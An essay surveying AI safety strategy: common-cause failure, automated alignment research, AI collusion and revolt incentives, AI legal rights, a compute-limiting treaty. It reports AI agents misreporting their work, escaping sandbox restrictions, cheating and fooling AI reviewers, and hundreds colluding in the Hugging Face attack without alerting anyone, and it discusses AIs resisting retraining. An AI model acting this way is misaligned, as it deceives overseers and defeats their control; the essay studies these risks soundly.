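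OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026, and confirmed on 28 September that the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. An ally would need to be persistent too, because its opponent won't give up when the task gets difficult.

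Mint also describes an incident with a different OpenAI model on 20 September. During training, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI found a problem through testing and gave up a planned product because of it, which is encouraging. But rejecting models that fail removes only those whose misalignment the tests detect. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes the same tests, they may get an aligned model or a misaligned one that has learned to pass them.

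More careful checking also takes time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next leading model from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The delay is at least six weeks, a considerable part of a typical lead, and Amodei said that no incident prompted it.

### When the rival's failure is evidence about the ally

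People need an ally most when somebody else's AI has turned out to be misaligned, so they need to know how likely the ally is to be misaligned in that situation. This probability may be much higher than the probability for either system considered alone, because of *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together through a shared flaw.

In a hypothetical case, an ally and a rival each have a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. Half of that risk comes from a possible flaw in a training method that both developers use, so there is a 5 percent chance that the flaw is present, which would make both systems misaligned. All other causes of misalignment are independent.

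If the shared flaw is absent, which has a probability of 95 percent, each system still has some chance *q* of failing for its own reasons. The total has to be 10 percent, so

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.053.

Both systems are misaligned if the shared flaw is present, or if it is absent and each fails separately. The chance of this is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

The rival is misaligned in 10 percent of cases, and both the rival and the ally are misaligned in about 5.3 percent. So when the rival is misaligned, the ally has about a 53 percent chance (0.053 / 0.10) of being misaligned too. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 10 percent.

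| Share of each system's 10% risk that comes from a common flaw | Chance that the ally is misaligned if the rival is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 75% | 76% |

Sharing a method makes it slightly less likely that at least one of the two systems is misaligned. In the example, that chance is about 15 percent, compared with 19 percent if their failures were independent. But the chance that both are misaligned, leaving people with no trustworthy system, is about five times as high. Adding more allies of the same kind hardly helps. With five systems, the shared flaw keeps the chance that all are misaligned at about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 100,000 if they failed independently.

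Developers could reduce the shared part by training the ally differently from the systems it might have to face. They would have to use a different method, different data, and a starting model that doesn't share a parent with those systems and wasn't trained on a rival's outputs. A less proven method could be worth using even if it were riskier by itself. An ally with a 20 percent chance of misalignment, independent of the rival's, is safer to rely on than one with the 53 percent chance above.

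The tests need to differ as well, or they may all miss the same flaw. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, objects that the assessment used very similar AI models as judges. It argues that Anthropic gave more reassurance than its evidence supported, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

People could also learn from the rival's failure. Suppose they work out which flaw caused it and develop a test that finds this flaw in the ally 80 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If the ally passes, its chance of being misaligned falls from 53 to about 21 percent. But this work takes time, and the rival would be loose while people did it. The leading developers already share many techniques, so half may not be too high a guess for the shared part.

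### Could aligned AIs align their successors?

An optimist can reply that people don't have to verify a very powerful ally themselves. They could align a modest AI, have it align a slightly more capable one, and so on. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* develops this idea in response to Yudkowsky and Soares.

In its first version, developers train roughly human-level AIs to follow instructions on limited tasks under close supervision, then count on this obedience carrying over when the AIs have much more freedom. The essay offers some evidence that it might. Models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English have also done so in other languages and in programming. The comparison with evolution is also less discouraging than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because most people still want children despite having contraception. Developers could then run,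 say, 10,000 copies of the AI equivalent of the best and most trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, and ask them to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

The second version requires less of the first AI. Developers begin with one they can trust only on machine-learning research that would take a human expert about 12 months. They ask it to build a successor they can trust on 24-month tasks, and that successor builds the next one. The weaker AI can train the stronger one in at least two ways. Many copies of it can work together to grade a single answer, or it can set questions whose answers it already has. For example, it could ask its successor to forecast events that have already happened, while hiding the outcomes. No AI has to align one much more intelligent than itself, and each generation might follow instructions in a wider range of situations than the one before.

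Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan in their book because they think an AI would have to surpass humanity's geniuses to solve the problem, and that nobody could trust such an AI before the problem was solved. The essay answers that year-long research tasks don't require that much intelligence, and that an AI trained to follow instructions on such tasks may well follow them on similar ones.

Several readers replied that this assumes the hardest part is already solved. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where people can check automatically whether it altered the tests. People have no equivalent check for whether a piece of alignment research makes the next AI more obedient or better at avoiding oversight. Another reader thought that an AI capable of doing a year of worthwhile research would have to be a general reasoner, and could therefore ask itself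 why it was following instructions at all.

Another objection is that alignment has to survive many steps. A reader asked what would happen if it had a 98 percent chance of surviving each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of surviving 10 of them is about 82 percent, and of surviving 50 about 36 percent. If people caught half of the failures and repeated those steps, the chance of surviving 50 would rise to about 60 percent. The hope in the essay is that errors shrink from one generation to the next instead of building up. The same reader doubted this, because each level of ability may bring a different kind of problem. Similarly, programmers have patched security holes for decades and still find more, partly because they keep adding new features.

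The essay's author conceded that early human-level AIs might scheme and said the question could go either way, but mainly claimed that near certainty of disaster is unjustified. He also argued that a model that schemes only rarely is less dangerous, because its copies usually report each other. One critic, who had co-written a study of covert behaviour in OpenAI models, replied that current techniques reduce it without eliminating it.

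The optimistic case is a reasonable answer to the claim that alignment is bound to fail. It gives much less support to the ally strategy, which needs a chain of AIs that people can rely on, not just one that might work. The chain is also exposed to common-cause failure, because each generation learns from the last and a flaw that the first AI doesn't detect in itself could pass to all the others.

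### An experiment with automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of this work. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each, it used a small open-weight model that showed the failure.

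Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score for each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores so that a method got zero if even one benchmark did not improve. They rejected methods that copied a stronger model, used test questions or clearly damaged general ability. For each failure, they also hid one benchmark from the copies.

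The best-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent. The comparison is uneven, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores.

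A smaller experiment comes closer to the optimist's chain. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had received some alignment training but not most of it. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. An earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), found that agents could outperform human researchers at the related problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

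A weaker model can cheaply do much of the known work of aligning a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. This could help the ally strategy by lowering the alignment tax.

It doesn't show that the chain would produce a trustworthy ally. People had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it, which gave the agent a score to improve. The most worrying flaw in an ally would be one that no benchmark detects, so an agent would have no score to work on. Chen and colleagues add that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with automated help.

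The agents' methods were also similar. On sycophancy, 98 percent used one basic approach, and on power seeking 95 percent used another. In the main study's simulated conversations, another Claude model played both the examiner and the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AIs with the same weights, data and training may make more closely related mistakes than human researchers do. It adds that training removes the mistakes human reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.

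Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent repeated an earlier run to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

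The methods may also have weakened instruction-following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each decline was within the margin of error, and the check for lost ability could have failed to detect drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. But a decline in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance, and following instructions is the first thing people would want from an ally.

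### A predictor instead of an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. Most developers now build agents, which choose actions to reach a goal. Scientist AI would only explain and predict. One part would produce theories about how the world works and give each a probability based on how well it fits the evidence. Another would answer questions by combining the predictions of all the theories.

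Bengio wants to use it partly as a guard on other AIs. Suppose an agent asks permission to shut down part of a network. A theory with a probability of 70 percent gives a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm, one with 20 percent gives 5 percent, and one with 10 percent gives 60 percent. The combined estimate is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.07.

If people had set the limit at 1 percent, the guard would refuse. The most probable theory predicts that the action is safe, but the guard also considers the less probable ones.

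A system without goals of its own would have no reason to pass a test dishonestly or to wait until it had more power. Scientist AI would also learn differently from an agent that developers reward for pleasing people. It would treat human statements as evidence to explain, so it could predict that someone will say something without accepting it as true. If these differences made its flaws unrelated to those of a rival agent, they would reduce the risk that both systems fail for the same reason.

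People might not be able to build it. Combining every plausible theory exactly is impossible in practice, and an approximation might leave out the theory that matters. Training for accurate prediction might produce hidden goals, especially if the system's answers influence the events it predicts. Its operators could also turn it into an agent, as they could with any of the passive systems that Aguirre would permit.

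The last problem is hard to avoid in an ally, since somebody has to act on the predictions. If people do it, they may be too slow against an AI that attacks thousands of machines in a minute. If a fast agent acts under the predictor's supervision, every check uses time and computing power, and an attacker needs no such checks. Suppose checking doubles the resources needed for defence. An ally with 8 times the attacker's resources could still hold if defence went from needing 3 units for each unit of attack to needing 6, but not if it went from 5 to 10.

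People could approve some emergency responses in advance, such as disconnecting a data centre, so the predictor would need to check them only once. The predictor would be better suited to slower work before an attack, such as examining software repairs, vaccine designs or plans to train another AI.

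## Would AI systems side with people or with each other?

An AI that guards a network or checks another AI's work is useful only if it sides with people when another AI turns against them. An aligned AI would do so by definition. A misaligned AI might also help if people offer it money, computing power or freedom to pursue its own aims, and it expects to get less by turning on them. Several AIs with conflicting aims might also restrain one another, because each would lose if a rival took control.

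Only an aligned AI would refuse to join a revolt that was certain to succeed. Paid AIs and rival AIs are safe as long as they gain more by helping people than by joining a revolt, so people who rely on them have to ask what each AI could gain by changing sides. Their advantage is that people could use them without solving alignment first.

### Why capable AIs might collude

*Collusion* means that AI systems cooperate with each other against the people they are meant to serve. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is likely once AIs are "smart enough to matter". *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on their book's website, compares people in charge of rival AIs to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in factions that fight each other, which helps the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs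 on a plot. This can work until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest, because they then have little reason to inform for a share of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the pressure on AIs to turn against people to peak when people are about to gain an aligned superintelligence. If misaligned AIs had done the research, they would be about to lose their last chance to take the universe's resources for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking sociopaths to complete a ritual that makes children rulers forever and leaves the sociopaths a pittance. An AI might behave well through years of smaller jobs and then change sides during this one, with nothing in its record to warn people.

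An AI monitor has to be clever enough to recognise the tricks of the AI it watches, but a monitor that clever might betray people too. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that current models can already send each other secret messages, even when developers have trained them separately.

Human conspirators often fail because they can't trust each other. The blogger Bayesian Investor argued in 2022 that AIs may find trust easier. They might exchange their internal representations of an idea instead of putting it into words, settle a contract within seconds, or read each other's code before agreeing how to divide control of the future. Checks and balances in the US constitution depend on limits to how well politicians can collude. If AIs can collude much better than people, people could end up like cats, which are good at getting individual humans to feed them but have no say when humans cooperate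 to spay them.

The same blogger doubts that AIs of roughly human ability would cooperate this well. Evolution strongly favoured humans who could predict other humans, but developers have no similar reason to select AIs for predicting other AIs. An AI's code may not reveal its aims in a form another AI can read, and an AI could lie about which code it is running. So there may be a period when AIs are useful but don't yet trust each other, though nobody knows how long it would last.

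### When a revolt pays

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Each AI gets 25 units of whatever it values by cooperating with people. A successful revolt yields 100 units, which the rebels divide equally, and a failed one yields nothing.

| Number of rebels | Chance of success | Expected gain for each rebel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 60% | 30 |
| 5 | 90% | 18 |

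Only a pair of AIs has a reason to revolt. A single AI does better by cooperating with people. Five AIs would almost certainly win a revolt, but each one's share of the prize would be so small that they too do better by cooperating.

Fairly modest monitoring could deter the pair. If people have a probability *d* of discovering the plot and stopping it before it starts, each rebel expects 30 × (1 − *d*), which is less than 25 when *d* is above about 17 percent. Two independent monitors that each catch one plot in ten would together catch 19 percent, which is just enough. If the monitors are copies of one model and miss the same plots, they catch only 10 percent, and each rebel still expects more than 25 from revolting.

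Distrust between the AIs also protects people, but how much depends on what an unwilling partner does. Say an AI believes that its partner will join with probability *t*. If a partner that declines merely stays out of it, the AI ends up revolting alone, so it expects

30*t* + 20(1 − *t*).

This is more than 25 when *t* is above 50 percent. If a partner that declines also reports the plot, and people then stop it, the AI expects only 30*t*, which is more than 25 only when *t* is above 83 percent. An AI that reports is therefore much more valuable to people than one that only refuses.

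People can reward AIs for reporting a planned revolt. An AI that another AI has invited to join expects 30 from the revolt, so a reward of more than 5 on top of its usual 25 makes informing the better choice. The children's treasure chest works this way while the children still control it. The AI also has to believe that people will remain in power and keep their promise.

A larger prize makes revolt more attractive. If success is worth 150 instead of 100, the expected gains become 30, 45 and 27, so groups of all three sizes do better by revolting. Revolt also becomes more attractive if cooperation is less rewarding. When people are about to gain an aligned superintelligence and will soon stop needing the other AIs, continued cooperation might be worth only 5, and even an AI with no partners would do better to revolt.

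The example also assumes that the rebels must divide what they win, but some prizes, such as a piece of information, don't need to be divided. If each rebel gets the full 100, a lone AI expects 20, each of two expects 60, and each of five expects 90, so the largest group has the strongest reason to revolt.

AIs outside the plot may also have something to lose. Suppose a third AI would lose its 25 if the pair won. The revolt fails 40 percent of the time, so the third AI can expect only 10 if it keeps quiet, but it keeps all 25 if it reports the plot. To keep it quiet, the pair would have to promise it 25 from the prize. Each of them could then expect 22.5, which is less than they get by cooperating with people. So an AI that people reward well has a selfish reason to stop a rogue one, and the rogue AIs may be unable to offer it enough to stay quiet and still gain from revolting. This protection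 fails if the third AI doesn't find out in time, or if it expects the rebels to treat it as well as people did.

### Several rival AIs or one ruler

LeCun and others who argue from numbers assume that most AIs will be on people's side. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) assumes instead that superintelligent AIs are already in power, and argues that people would still be safer under several of them than under one. The rivals would have different aims, and none could destroy or control the others.

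Wu thinks such a balance could last for a long time, because resisting domination usually takes less effort than achieving it. The United States got nuclear weapons first but did not gain control of the world. A small lead in AI might not be decisive either, particularly if the leader's progress slowed and the others caught up. Wu accepts that a single AI would have one advantage, since its parts would all share its aims and have no reason to betray it. This is a drawback for people, because no part would have a reason to inform on the rest.

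In Wu's worst case, the AIs enslave people as long as people are useful, and later don't care if famine or disease wipes them out. This is about as bad as being ruled by a single hostile AI. Competition therefore improves people's chances only if at least one rival AI wants them to survive or needs something from them.

If each of five AIs had an independent 10 percent chance of caring about people, the chance that at least one did would be about 41 percent. If the same cause could make all of them fail to care, the chance could be close to 10 percent. An AI that cared would also have to be strong enough to bargain for people, and people might not survive a fight between the other AIs.

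Bayesian Investor considers a more hopeful scenario in which developers build many AIs that each approximate human values with random mistakes. If the mistakes were unrelated and the AIs had equal bargaining power, their compromises would come close to what people want. The blogger calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect the mistakes to be mostly unrelated.

That post was largely a reply to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that expresses hope that a variety of AIs will provide checks and balances. The book says people must above all prevent a takeover by any one power, because powerful positions attract people who want power. Bayesian Investor disagrees, and would much rather live under an AI dictator that faithfully served Vladimir Putin's goals than die. People who most fear tyranny thus have a reason to want many AIs, even at some risk of collusion. For people who most fear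 extinction, the choice depends on whether a single AI would be aligned with anyone.

Bayesian Investor summarises the researcher Eric Drexler's proposals for making collusion harder. Developers would use several different systems to propose answers and others, with opposing objectives, to criticise them, so that any one critic could expose a deception. Each system would see only the information it needed for its task and would have no memory of earlier tasks, so it couldn't build up trust with a partner or return a favour later.

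The blogger thinks the burdens are bearable, but that ordinary software developers won't take them on unless concern about collusion is widespread. The blogger sees a 50 percent chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

These restrictions suit some kinds of defensive work better than others. An AI can examine a vaccine design or a software repair with no memory of its last job. But an AI defending a network needs to remember what the attacker did yesterday and see what is happening on many machines. Developers would therefore have to relax the restrictions for the kind of AI that could do the most damage by changing sides.

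### Keeping the peace through law and trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting humans by giving advanced AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious. It concerns moderately powerful misaligned AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a war against people.

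Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its aims overlap with the developer's by 40 percent, the developer would benefit from replacing it with one whose aims overlap by 80 percent. The AI has a reason to resist, since it can't pursue its aims after being deleted or retrained. Governments would probably take the developer's side, so the AI also has a reason to disable anyone else who might intervene.

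Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. People can attack an AI by shutting it down or retraining it.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | People 1,000, AIs 1,000 | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People ignore** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | People 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

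If the AIs ignore people, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the AIs. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. The same payoffs apply to the AIs, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and that order reflects assumptions that attacking has an advantage over defending and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

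Salib and Goldstein reject some simpler remedies. Threatening to punish a misaligned AI achieves little if the AI already expects to be deleted. A promise not to shut AIs down isn't credible, because people might break it as AIs became more capable. A contract in which humans and AIs agreed never to attack each other would be impossible to enforce, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

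Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own aims. Both sides gain because each values what it gets more than what it gives, and they can repeat such exchanges as long as neither destroys the other. Courts could also punish AIs more effectively, since an AI with property and contracts has something to lose.

To see how much trade would be needed, let *T* be what all future trade is worth to each side. Peace then gives each side 3,000 + *T*, which is better than a successful surprise attack if *T* is above 2,000. Trade worth 500 a year would pass that mark in a little over four years. But if one side expects an attack, it still does better to attack, because 1,000 is more than nothing. Trade makes peace a stable outcome without removing war as another one. For peace to be the better choice, each side must believe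 that the other will keep it with a probability of more than

1,000 / (*T* − 1,000).

The probability has to be above 67 percent if *T* is 2,500, but 11 percent is enough if *T* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be enormous, in which case peace could last despite considerable mistrust.

The bargain fails once AIs no longer need people. Salib and Goldstein concede that sufficiently powerful AIs might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. They think comparative advantage could make this point further off than many expect. For example, suppose an AI could earn $1,000 an hour from research and $20 an hour from bookkeeping. It would gain by paying a person $15 to do an hour of bookkeeping and spending its own hour on research, even if it was the better bookkeeper.

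This explains why an AI would buy human labour, but not why it would let people keep their land and energy. If a person's work is worth 20 units a day to the AI and the resources that keep the person alive are worth 50, the AI gains more by taking the resources, unless taking them is difficult or risky. The AI would also need less human labour as it built more computers and robots. If both sides can foresee when the AIs will be strong enough to stop trading, people have a reason to attack before then, which gives the AIs a reason to attack even earlier.

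Reputation might help keep AIs honest with people if AIs still needed each other, since an AI that broke its agreements with people might lose the trust of other AIs, including its trading partners. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect AIs to have no trouble colluding with other AIs that have betrayed humans. An AI might see breaking a contract with people as no threat to its own contracts with other AIs, much as humans who cheat animals can still be honest with each other.

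Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AIs as one player, partly because many copies with the same goals could act as a single decision-maker. It therefore covers whether AIs as a group would keep the peace, but not whether one AI would inform on another. The law can reward AIs for good conduct and punish them for bad conduct only if courts can tell one AI from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a household asks an AI to speed up its internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from several other companies. Months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible.

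Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could own property and lose it in a lawsuit, and it would need a secure digital certificate to take any legally valid action. Because the AIs in charge would depend on the company's money and computing power, they would have a reason to audit the AIs under them and give control only to those that shared their goals. Like the third AI in the revolt example, they would act as checks on other AIs to protect what they owned.

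An A-corp whose managers had removed the AIs with different aims from their own might be a good place to plan a revolt, because those AIs would be the most likely to report it. Arbel and colleagues argue that such companies would obey the law to keep their assets, even if none of the AIs cared about lawfulness. That argument holds as long as courts can take the assets away.

### The attack on Hugging Face

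The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence of how current AIs behave when they can cooperate against their instructions. To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 took part in the attack.

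The agents apparently wanted to get a passing score. Some of the test tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They mainly hoped to find information in Hugging Face's systems about how the automatic scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. Agents could have more than one reason, but only 21 gave helping other agents or the group as one. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

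The agents still helped each other a great deal. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. One had a large budget left and hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit, but agreed after other agents urged it to. METR didn't notice any agents free-riding. Each AI in the revolt example cares only about its own share, but these agents often acted as if they cared about the others' success too. They also had nothing to divide, since one reliable way of fooling the scorer would have worked for all of them.

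No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had even considered it. Some of these thought that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the other agents instead. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided to stay out entirely. It acted like the partner in the revolt example who refuses to join but doesn't report the plot, and who deters far fewer plots than an informer does.

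This counts against the hope that a model's copies will usually report each other if one of them schemes. But these agents were not working as monitors and had no obvious reward for reporting, so this isn't a fair test of every such arrangement. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of the behaviour, though METR did not investigate this.

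AI agents don't always treat another AI as a partner. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents that disguised forbidden plans were trying to deceive the AI reviewer rather than recruit it.

There was distrust at Hugging Face as well. Agents sometimes came into conflict, and one admitted to having accidentally impersonated another. Within days, the agents had started to solve the conspirators' problem of trust with a tool that people already use. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had begun using digital signatures to prove who had written a message, although at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

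The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had written an innocent description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's software. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, but could not rule it out, and warned that reading the transcripts might have made colluding with other agents more salient to it.

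About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore fairly direct evidence about whether copies of one model would side with each other, weaker evidence about two models from the same developer, and very little evidence about systems from different developers. All the agents had the same type of task and would have benefited from the same cheat, whereas AIs from competing companies might have conflicting aims and be less inclined to see each other as peers.

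Agents have also communicated without authorization outside this incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI's agents had been using similar message boards in training since May. METR reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards in separate incidents. For now, these findings are a reason to choose a monitor from a different developer than the AI it watches and to give it a clear way to reach a person, though they don't show that the monitor would use that channel.

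## Can dangerous AI be prevented, and for how long?

Preventing anyone from building an AI capable of taking over would remove the need to work out whose side it would take. But a ban would have to keep working as chips, algorithms and political leaders change.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The researchers believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it soon, but acknowledge that governments lack the political will.

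### What the draft treaty would restrict

Nobody can reliably predict an AI's capabilities before it is trained, so the draft limits how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train one.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it and the developer uses only techniques on an official list |
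| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The main limit is strict enough that the treaty would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the ones whose weights are public, but the limit on further training would stop people from greatly improving them. The coalition could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

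To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could visit it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

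Companies could keep their data centres and keep running existing models. Inspectors would monitor electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

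Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a centre with 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. China has begun to develop its own supply chain, so new chips may become harder to track.

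The treaty would also restrict research into better general training methods, training on widely scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could keep track of that many people, but a handful working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

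### Who would catch and stop a violator?

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council governing the treaty, and each would have a veto. Each would also check compliance itself, using satellites and other intelligence. Member states would protect people who reported secret projects and offer them asylum. If the council agreed, inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

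Since the council decides by consensus, either government could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other government but would not prove a violation, so verification would depend heavily on spies and informers.

Members would normally respond to a violation with sanctions or other pressure. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its equipment by military force. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they couldn't use the attack to take territory or change the government. Members could also use these powers against countries that had never signed the agreement.

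Much of the draft follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and got nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them. A nuclear treaty can still be useful after several failures, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one failure of an AI treaty would be enough to kill everyone.

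A government could also break the treaty openly. Suppose it expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At the per-chip speed assumed for the 16-chip cluster, the data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Building a superintelligence would probably take longer than one training run, especially if the restrictions had slowed research. But other governments might have only weeks to choose between sanctions and an attack.

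Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people wouldn't lose the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that close monitoring and a firm willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

### Why the limits would have to tighten

The limits in the draft treaty, like those Aguirre proposes, would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years as it did when the treaty began.

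The table shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep the permitted ability constant. The last column gives the time an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need to reach that limit.

| Years after the treaty begins | Limit that allows the same ability | Time needed by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ operations | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
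| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After about four years, the upper limit would have fallen almost to the treaty's monitoring threshold. Regulators could make owners declare smaller clusters, but they would have to inspect more and more people. Eventually, ordinary home computers could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

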